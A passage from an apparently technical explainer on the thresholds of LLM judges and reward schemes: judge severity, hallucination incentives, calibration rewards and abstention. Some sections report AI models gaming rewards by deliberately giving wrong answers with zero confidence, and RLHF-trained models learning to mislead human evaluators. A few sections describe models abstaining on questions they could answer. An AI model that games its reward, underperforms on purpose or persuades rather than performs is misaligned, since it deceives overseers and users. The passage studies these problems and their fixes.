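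A single correction for each model would not have been enough, because the models' thresholds varied with the question and the order of the questions. The models were especially ready to say that a comment was hate speech overall, but they were generally more reluctant than their other answers implied to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Reversing the order of the ten questions made four of the nine models significantly more reluctant to flag comments, lowering their odds of choosing the next more hateful grade by 24% to 46%.

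The models' severity also varied with the group a comment targeted. All nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity implied, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Of 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 differed significantly from what a single severity would predict. A chatbot trained on these verdicts could learn a different standard for each group. These differences are measured against human raters rather than an independent truth, so they don't establish whose standard is better.

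*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preregistered audit, measures how far apart judge models' thresholds can be. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored essays 30 points above the human reference, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below it. Yet all twelve had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because subtracting 100 points from every score leaves it unchanged, so developers who choose a judge by its correlation with human scores don't learn anything about its threshold.

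Trained human raters differ much less in severity than the models do. On four sets of English essays, the average scores of two trained raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the most severe and most lenient models was 15–33%. Part of this contrast comes from comparing the extremes of eleven models with only two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' severities still varied 8 to 15 times as much as those of the human raters.

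A new version of the same judge can also have a different threshold. All five version changes in the audit shifted the average score by more than chance would explain:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

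The shifts differ in direction, even among one company's models. A developer who upgraded the judge from Sonnet 4.5 to the stricter 4.6 during training could mistake the lower scores for a decline in the model being trained. Whether the upgrade also affected learning would depend on the reward. If the reward is the score itself, standardising scores within a group removes a constant shift. If the reward is 1 for a score above a pass mark and 0 otherwise, a stricter judge changes which outputs earn a 1.

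Sunkavalli applied a pass mark of 600 to the scores from Nova Lite, which was almost as severe a judge as Sonnet 4.6. False rejections, where Nova Lite failed an essay that the human reference passed, made up 56% of all essays, and false approvals made up 1%. After a correction based on 100 essays with human scores, false rejections fell to 10% and false approvals rose to 16%, which reduced total errors from 57% to 26%. The remaining errors came mostly from the judge's weak agreement with the human scores, which adjusting the threshold cannot improve. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge made them more stable but not more accurate.

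A constant correction also assumes the judge is equally severe at every level of quality. On two of the four sets of English essays, all eleven models were more severe on strong essays than on weak ones, but the pattern was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth. A judge that is more severe on strong work understates the difference between good and excellent, so training on its scores would give less reward for improving work that is already good.

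Developers can detect a change of threshold with little effort by having both versions of a judge score the same outputs. With 20 essays, this check had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, while detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, so the gap between a model's scores and the human scores is not entirely the model's error. The differences between versions do not depend on the human scores.

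### What shifts a judge model's threshold

The wording of a prompt can move a model's threshold as much as a change of version. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six small language models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, whether a human or an AI had written various German texts. He compared each base model, trained only to predict text, with the version trained further to be an assistant. He also varied the order of the two answers and told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI.

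Changing the order of the answers shifted the criterion c by 0.78 on average, and raising the stated share from 20% to 80% shifted it by 1.19. In a third of the comparisons, the stated share had no effect on c because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the share. Sensitivity changed much less, by about 0.16 and 0.14 respectively, with no consistent direction. A developer who tells a judge that most outputs are good therefore mainly lowers its threshold.

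An ideal observer would also adjust to the stated share, by the amount Bayes' rule gives. The odds that a text comes from an AI start at 1 to 4 when the share is 20% and at 4 to 1 when it is 80%. Whatever the text contains, raising the share from 20% to 80% should raise the logarithm of the odds by ln(4) − ln(1/4) = ln(16), or about 2.77. The base models moved by only 6–51% of this amount, and Landy reports a similar under-adjustment in people. Five of the six assistants moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount.

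The assistants overreacted partly because they gave more extreme probabilities in general. The overreaction also shrank in two of them when the sentence gave the share of human texts first. The models were poor at the task, and several tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts, so judges that can tell the two apart might use a stated base rate differently. Even so, a judge prompt that mentions how common faults are should give the true figure, and developers should check how much the figure changes the verdicts.

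*LLMs as Signal Detectors* found that temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, affected both the model's threshold, or criterion, and its sensitivity. The preregistered hypothesis was that only the criterion would shift. The study had three small models answer trivia questions and used the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the strength of the evidence that the answer was correct. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 shifted the criterion, but it also increased the area under the ROC curve, a measure of sensitivity, by 0.07 to 0.15 in every condition.

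The higher sensitivity did not mean that the models were more accurate. One model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34% over the same range. At high temperatures, models give more varied answers, and many are wrong in improbable ways that make them easy to separate from the correct ones. This differs from judging somebody else's output, which the judge's temperature cannot change. When Sunkavalli ran judges at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, each judge's average severity changed by no more than 9 points out of 1,000, although between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores disappeared at 0. For judges that return only a short score, temperature in this range mostly adds noise and barely moves the threshold.

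### A trainer whose standard rises with the learner

A single evaluator's threshold can also move. The research on screeners found that people who receive feedback tend to become more lenient when faults are rare, but a person teaching a learner may become stricter as it improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues demonstrated this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people online to train the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. People rated each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

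The dog's behaviour was the same for everyone in the third and last round, when it avoided the green squares but took a detour. Only the first two rounds differed. Some people had seen a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, others had seen the same detour, and others had seen a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. Their responses to the first step of the last round were:

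| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers praised a step when it improved on what the dog had done before and punished the same step when it didn't. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as learning proceeds, but that could be due to fatigue. Fatigue doesn't explain why trainers switched from praise to punishment for the same step.

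Changing standards cause trouble for a learner that treats feedback as a fixed reward. TAMER, an earlier method for training robots, learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action and then chooses the action with the highest prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still and the trainer gave it one small reward, but the robot then drove forward.

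Suppose the rapid rewards had added up to a prediction of 8 for staying still, and the prediction for driving forward was 5. A single reward of 1 is well below 8, so TAMER lowers its prediction for staying still. Once that prediction falls below 5, the robot drives forward. The trainer meant to encourage staying still, or perhaps saw no need to praise it as much as before, but the reward led the robot to stop doing it.

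MacGlashan and colleagues proposed a method called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which interprets feedback as an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then continues with its present policy. V(s) is the average it can expect in that situation. The advantage is positive for an action that is better than the learner's present level and negative for one that is worse. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +5 when the learner almost always chooses the worst action, and about −5 once it almost always chooses the best. The best action's advantage shrinks from about +10 towards zero as the learner chooses it more often, so a trainer who stops praising it is being consistent.

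COACH changes the policy directly, without predicting feedback. After each action it adjusts the policy's parameters by

learning rate × feedback × ∇ ln π(a | s),

where the last term is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Any positive feedback, however small, therefore strengthens the action, and no feedback leaves the policy as it was. Group-relative training also measures rewards against the learner's present level, but it calculates that level from the other answers in the group, whereas COACH relies on the trainer to judge it.

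With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. The trainer was one of COACH's inventors and used techniques that suit it, so the result is more an illustration than a fair comparison. People's feedback in the dog experiment also matches the advantage only roughly. Repeating a usual detour has an advantage of zero, but people punished the dog for it, perhaps because they expected progress.

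Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can learn a worse policy when trainers do not give feedback as an advantage. This happens because COACH ignores the discount factor γ, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it arrives one step later. In one of their examples, a learner can go left for a reward of 4 now and 10 at the next step, or right for 10 now. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, which exceeds 10 only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so if the trainer's feedback is the reward for each step, COACH goes left even when right is better.

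Shah and colleagues reach the same conclusion for yes-or-no feedback, where the trainer gives 1 for the action they would choose and 0 for any other. Their argument is weaker here, because if the number of steps is fixed, always taking the approved action earns the most approvals at any discount factor. But if success ends the task, a learner that adds up approvals may gain by delaying it. With feedback that equals the advantage, COACH should still converge. Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ, and they prove that it converges with all three kinds of feedback. The proofs assume a perfectly consistent trainer, and the experiments used simulated feedback.

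A chatbot's answer to one prompt is usually a single decision, so discounting matters less there than a rising standard. Suppose evaluators judge an early model whose outputs have an average quality of 0, and set their threshold at 0. A year later they judge a model with an average quality of 2, and their threshold has risen to 2. An average output wins approval half of the time in both years. A reward model trained only on the later verdicts would still favour better outputs, and the higher threshold would keep its reward steep around the new model's average quality. But if developers combine both years' verdicts without recording when each was given, the reward model learns that outputs of quality 0 and 2 are equally good. To prevent this, developers could ask evaluators to judge some of the early outputs again, which would put both years' verdicts on a common scale, as marking the same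 set of essays does for two examiners.

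## Question answering graded right or wrong

A model asked a factual question can answer or say "I don't know", and it has its own threshold, the confidence above which it answers. The grader chooses the scoring rule, which sets the payoffs that shape this threshold. In this section, t is the threshold, expressed as a probability, and p is the probability that the model's best answer is right.

### Why guessing pays

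In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading encourages them.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p on average, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. This is true even of a date picked at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

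Now let a wrong answer cost L points. An attempt earns

p − (1 − p) × L

on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A grader who wants the model to answer only above confidence t should therefore set the penalty at

L = t/(1 − t).

| Threshold, t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
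| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but that would put the threshold at two-thirds.) Giving credit for abstention has the same effect as penalising wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" t, subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t produces the scores in the penalty version.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The survey shows that the incentive to guess is common, but not how much of the hallucination in current models it causes.

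Right-or-wrong grading can make the model with more errors look better. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower. Better knowledge would leave a model with fewer questions to guess at, though some questions have no findable answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations are still not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

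Training on right-or-wrong rewards creates the same incentive. If two answers in a group of eight are right, group-relative training gives "I don't know" the same advantage (−0.58) as a wrong answer. *KARL* (2026) reports that such rewards raised accuracy but suppressed abstention entirely.

### Telling a model the payoffs

The simplest remedy would be to state the scoring rule in the question and let the model adjust. Kalai and colleagues call this an open rubric and tested it on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They offered credit for abstention equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were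 right.

The open rubric changed which methods looked worth adopting. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who judged by accuracy would reject it. The method improved the score at every penalty under the open rubric. With no penalty, abstaining makes no sense, so the model instead chose the better of its two answers.

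Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found even less adjustment. They told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, and asked them to answer or abstain, in some runs with a confidence score as well. At a penalty of 100, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when confidence is above 99%. The abstention rate and the stated confidence barely changed with the penalty. Explicitly telling models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

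The two studies used different models, questions and wording, and any of these differences could explain why one found some movement and the other found hardly any. Wang and colleagues tested many smaller models, and their questions included very difficult ones from HLE.

They also applied the threshold from outside the model, using a rule that replaced its answer with an abstention whenever its stated confidence was below L/(1 + L). On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models. With scores divided by 1 + L to make different penalties comparable, GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17.

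Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. That is only part of the problem, because all ten models still scored below zero, the score for abstaining every time. Their stated confidence was far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's, for example, averaged 91% and was off from its actual accuracy by about 84 percentage points. No rule for using confidence scores can work well when the scores are so wrong.

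### Thresholds for acting

Models that answer too readily are not necessarily bold in other decisions. Dong and colleagues measured when 44 open models consider an action worthwhile. Each of their 1,880 questions describes a situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A fixed rule scores how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal, and the right answer is yes if the score is above zero. A model's threshold is the score at which it says yes half of the time, and its sensitivity is measured by how sharply its answers shift from no to yes as the score rises.

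With reasoning switched off, 18 of the 21 models whose thresholds the test could estimate were too reluctant to act. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family, but size did not determine the threshold. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10 on a scale from −3 to +3. A model's threshold on this test also did not predict its threshold for calling software tools, with a correlation of −0.01 across 18 models. A developer therefore has to measure the threshold separately for each kind of decision.

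A change of threshold does carry over to other tasks. The four models mentioned earlier, which learned to imitate altered copies of themselves, also became more ready to act when tested on six unrelated benchmarks. Accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had been too reluctant to act, but usually fell where it had been too ready, in one case by about ten points. Training on the correct answers rather than the altered copies improved sensitivity and raised accuracy on held-out questions by 17 to 24 points, but the gain in sensitivity did not extend to the other benchmarks.

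The right direction for the shift depends on the task. On five benchmarks, Dong and colleagues pushed five models towards acting, without retraining them, and accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When they used fifty labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the push, accuracy fell in only one combination.

### A reward for honest confidence

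If stating the payoffs is not enough, developers can change the training reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give both an answer and a confidence score, s, between 0 and 1. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier score from the usual reward for a right answer. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome:

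reward = y − (s − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one loses only 0.01.

An obvious worry is that the model could protect its confidence score by answering badly on purpose. A wrong answer with zero confidence has a perfect Brier score. To see why this doesn't pay, take the average reward for an answer that is right with probability p:

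p − [p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²].

Its slope with respect to s is 2(p − s), so the reward is greatest when s = p, and honesty is the best policy for any given answer. Substituting s = p reduces the bracket to p(1 − p), which leaves an average reward of

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. The deliberately wrong answer earns 0, the minimum.

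Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some relevant paragraphs so the model would often lack the information it needed. The table compares RLCR with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence.

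| | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also made the confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.50 with the ordinary reward, no better than chance, and 0.69 with RLCR. An area of 0.69 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7 in the equal-width model, so the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly.

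On mathematics, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy fell only from 72.9% to 72.7%. But a separate classifier, trained to predict which of the model's answers were right, had the same calibration error and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's clearest advantage over the classifier was on unfamiliar questions, where RLCR's calibration error was 0.25 and the classifier's was 0.33. Even on those questions, the RLCR model could give high confidence to several answers that contradict one another.

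### Gaming the confidence score

The proof that honesty pays depends on the weight of the Brier score. With a weight of w, the average reward for an honest answer is

p − w × p(1 − p).

At w = 2 this equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. In that range, a model would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. The weight must be at most 1 for a better answer to always raise the model's expected score.

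Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that models do learn this trick. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a similar version of HotpotQA, sorted by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier weight of 1 (as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
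| Brier weight of 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With the double weight, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model gave up on questions it was likely to get wrong. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but did no visible damage on another, so the flaw does not always appear in training. By the end of some runs, the model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

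Tan and colleagues also connect confidence rewards to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. This connection helps with another objection, that nobody knows the right t. The harm from a wrong answer depends on how the answer is used. A mistaken acronym is usually harmless, but a mistaken load limit for a lift can be dangerous.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a benchmark can use any value of t if the question states it, since a good model should adapt to them all. A confidence score makes even that unnecessary. Suppose the model states s without knowing t, and the grader counts its answer at every threshold below s. Give each threshold the weight 2(1 − t). A right answer then earns

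∫₀ˢ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − s)²,

and a wrong one costs

∫₀ˢ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = s².

RLCR uses exactly these rewards, so training with it is equivalent to training on all the thresholds at once, with more weight on the low ones. Each user can then choose a threshold after training.

Weighting every threshold equally punishes overconfidence more, and in the experiments of Tan and colleagues such rewards tended to make models less overconfident. But with equal weights, accuracy on one mathematics dataset was 30–43% lower than with the right-or-wrong reward, although in theory the model could not increase its reward by answering badly.

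More recent results also suggest that improving calibration lowers accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics problems. Compared with a right-or-wrong reward, RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for an 8B Llama model.

Their own method, RL-ARC, lowered it by 0.3 to 2.8 points. In RL-ARC, the model also gives a confidence score for its reasoning, and two penalties are added to the RLCR reward. One penalises a gap between the two confidence scores when the answer is right, and the other penalises confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, RL-ARC's calibration error was 0.16 to 0.19, compared with 0.20 to 0.28 for RLCR and about 0.5 for the right-or-wrong reward.

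Part of that improvement may come from a built-in bias towards understating confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1, the reward is greatest when the model states a confidence of p/(1 + p − p²), where p is the probability that the answer is right. For an answer with an even chance of being right, that is 40%. This bias can improve an overconfident model's average confidence without improving its judgment of individual answers. Still, on unfamiliar questions Qwen3-8B's confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than with RLCR (0.69 against 0.66). An error of 0.16 or more is too large for a user who needs to distinguish 80% from 95%.

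### Approving "I don't know"

A one-bit reward can discourage guessing, as a finer scale can, if the criterion for earning it changes. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses such a reward, called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). A search finds web documents relevant to the prompt, and a second language model compares them with the whole response. The reward is 0 if anything in the response contradicts the documents and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the same reward as a right answer.

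They trained Qwen3-8B this way and then tested it on factual questions from PopQA and difficult science questions from GPQA, with prompts that allowed it to abstain. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On GPQA it abstained on 27.5%, and its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. The next table shows the results per 100 questions, scored with Kalai and colleagues' penalties.

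| | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.4 | 18.0 | 48.8 | 44.2 |
| Wrong | 71.2 | 26.8 | 50.0 | 28.3 |
| "I don't know" | 8.4 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 27.5 |
| Score with no penalty | 20.4 | 18.0 | 48.8 | 44.2 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −50.8 | −8.8 | −1.2 | +15.9 |

On PopQA, the model gave up about 2 right answers to avoid 44 wrong ones. This lowers its score under ordinary grading but raises it substantially when each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. The penalised score is still negative because fewer than half of the attempted answers are right, so even this model answers too readily for a threshold of 0.5.

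Training mainly changed the model's threshold for answering, not its knowledge. When Chen and colleagues required an answer to every question, accuracy was almost the same as before training, at 20.6% against 20.2% on PopQA and 48.8% against 48.2% on GPQA. If training changed only which questions the model attempts, the trained model still attempts 88% of the PopQA questions it used to get right and 38% of those it used to get wrong. Treating these shares as the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) gives a d′ of about 1.5. The same calculation for GPQA gives about 1.15, which fits the greater loss of right answers there.

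It may seem odd that the model answers at all, since an attempt earns p on average and abstaining always earns 1. The drift penalty supplies the counterweight. Suppose the model simply chooses between attempting a question and abstaining. By the formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of abstaining by exp((1 − p)/β). If the starting model abstains 1% of the time, abstaining becomes the more likely choice when p is below

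1 − β × ln(99),

which is 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.77 at β = 0.05. The drift penalty thus sets the threshold that a penalty for errors would otherwise set, and weakening it makes the model more cautious. Chen and colleagues saw a related problem when they set the penalty too low: the model learned to write very short, uninformative responses, which leave little for the documents to contradict.

Binary RAR also did better than a graded reward, VeriScore, which measures the share of a response's factual claims that documents support. In longer responses, the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with Binary RAR and to 40.6% with VeriScore. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, hardly changed with Binary RAR (54.7 to 53.9) but fell to 42.2 with VeriScore.

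The graded reward is easier to exploit, because a model can raise its share of supported claims by adding true but trivial or irrelevant statements. Under Binary RAR, such padding does not raise the reward for a response that contains an error. Biographies written by the trained model had fewer than half as many claims as before (13.6, down from 30.0) but almost as many correct ones (8.6, down from 8.8).

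Having only two values was not enough to produce this advantage. When Chen and colleagues converted VeriScore to one bit by approving any response that scored at least 0.5, response quality still suffered. The cutoff for approval has to be in the right place. A well-placed cutoff can provide some of the benefits of a finer scale, in this case by discouraging guesses. It can't supply the confidence score that RLCR produces, so a user with more at stake can't raise the confidence threshold later.

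### When models abstain too much

Rewarding abstention can also backfire. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, and the model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time. An attempt earns −0.4 on average, so training favours abstaining. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero and learning stops. The model then no longer attempts problems on which more practice might have raised its success rate to 80%.

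*KARL* observed this collapse with fixed three-way rewards. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives it mathematically and calls its results a "dynamical caveat" to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. The penalty formula gives the right threshold for a model whose ability is fixed, but training is supposed to improve that ability.

Some developers respond by adjusting the reward for abstaining to the question's difficulty. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) bases this reward on how often an earlier version of the model, trained without the option to abstain, answered the question correctly. A further adjustment corrects the model if it abstains much more or less often than those success rates justify.

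*TIAR* (2026) criticises the fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 because they set the threshold at 0.5 for every question. Its own reward for abstaining runs from +1 when all attempts fail to −1 when all succeed. But abstaining and attempting both earn 0 when half of the attempts succeed, so the threshold is still 0.5. The new reward only changes the strength of the incentive on either side of the threshold, which discourages abstention on questions the model can usually answer.

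RLCR avoids this kind of collapse in another way, by having the model attempt every question and state a low confidence when it is unsure, so it keeps practising on hard problems. The decision to withhold an answer can wait until a user asks a question.

Too much caution is also a drawback in finished products. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) compared three commercial systems that answer questions from a customer's documents. They used a penalty of 4, which sets the threshold at 0.8, but did not tell the systems about it. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the systems.

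| System | Right | "I don't know" | Right when it answered | Score per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 0.767 |

Gemini ranked first on accuracy, and OpenAI ranked first on the penalised score. CustomGPT.ai abstained most often but was no more accurate than OpenAI when it answered, so its extra abstentions meant fewer right answers without preventing more errors. In pilot runs, a third of its failures were abstentions on questions whose answers were in the text it had retrieved.

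The scores also penalise any answer, even a correct one, to 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents. Three rounds of these questions made 54 trials, and Gemini gave an answer in 53 of them, OpenAI in 12 and CustomGPT.ai in 9. Of Gemini's 53 answers, 33 were factually correct, presumably from what the model had learned in training. Ordinary grading would count those 33 as successes, but a customer who wanted answers only from the supplied documents would count all 53 as failures.

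## Approval won by persuasion rather than quality

An evaluator's ability to tell good outputs from bad, measured by d′, depends partly on the outputs. If training makes wrong answers more convincing, their bell curve moves towards that of the right answers and d′ falls, however careful the evaluator is. More wrong answers then clear the same threshold, so the approval rate rises and the model appears to improve.

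### People who made more mistakes after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward that stands in for human verdicts. They used it to train two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote Python programs for difficult algorithm problems.

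Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could refer to the story. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval.

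The experiment used three rewards:

- For questions, a task-specific reward model imitated people's judgments of single answers and their arguments.
- Also for questions, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one.
- For programs, the reward was 1 for passing the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

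| Reward | Change in approval rate | Human error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness hardly changed, and with the general reward Wen and colleagues measured a fall of 1.8 points. These figures are enough to work out where the extra approvals came from. The approval rate consists of true and false approvals, the error rate of false approvals and false rejections, and the share of correct outputs of true approvals and false rejections. Therefore

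false approvals = ½ × (approval rate + error rate − share correct),

where every term is a share of all outputs. With the general reward, false approvals rose by ½ × (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) = 9.3 points, which is nearly the whole 9.4-point rise in approval. On programs, if correctness did not change, false approvals again account for the whole rise. With the task-specific reward they rose by about 11 points while true approvals fell by about 5.

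### Lower sensitivity or a lower threshold?

Calculating H, F, d′ and c also requires correctness and F from before training. Correctness was then about 52% on questions and 35% on programs, according to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. Wen and colleagues report F before training only for outputs that were wrong both before and after training, so the table uses that rate as an estimate for all wrong outputs. The table also assumes that correctness stayed the same in the first and third rows.

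| Reward | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 55% → 46% | 41% → 64% | 0.36 → −0.44 | +0.05 → −0.12 |
| Questions, general | 65% → 67% | 47% → 64% | 0.46 → 0.09 | −0.15 → −0.40 |
| Programs | 66% → 65% | 30% → 52% | 0.94 → 0.35 | +0.07 → −0.22 |

Wen and colleagues also report F values after training of 65.1%, 70.2% and 47.9% for the outputs that were wrong both times. Using those rates instead changes d′ by less than 0.1 and c by up to 0.18, but c still falls in every row.

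By these measures the evaluators became less sensitive and more lenient, but their threshold probably stayed the same. The same people judged both sets of outputs without knowing which model had produced them, so they could hardly have applied a lower standard to one set. With the second and third rewards, H barely changed while F rose sharply, as one would expect if the threshold stayed fixed and the wrong outputs moved up towards it by about 0.4 to 0.6 noise units. In that case, c fell because it is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which also moved up.

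Asking these evaluators to be stricter would have achieved little, because at a d′ of 0.09 no threshold gives a Youden's J above 0.04. On programs, the best possible J fell from 0.36 to 0.14.

The error rate of 58.5% is above one half, so the evaluators would have made fewer errors by tossing a coin. When right and wrong outputs are about equally common, an error rate above one half means J is negative. Here the evaluators approved about 64% of wrong answers and 46% of right ones. If a developer used such verdicts as the next reward, training would favour wrong answers, as it did when Rad and colleagues set J below zero. With only 250 questions, however, chance could shift the error rate by six points or more, so J is probably negative, but this is not certain.

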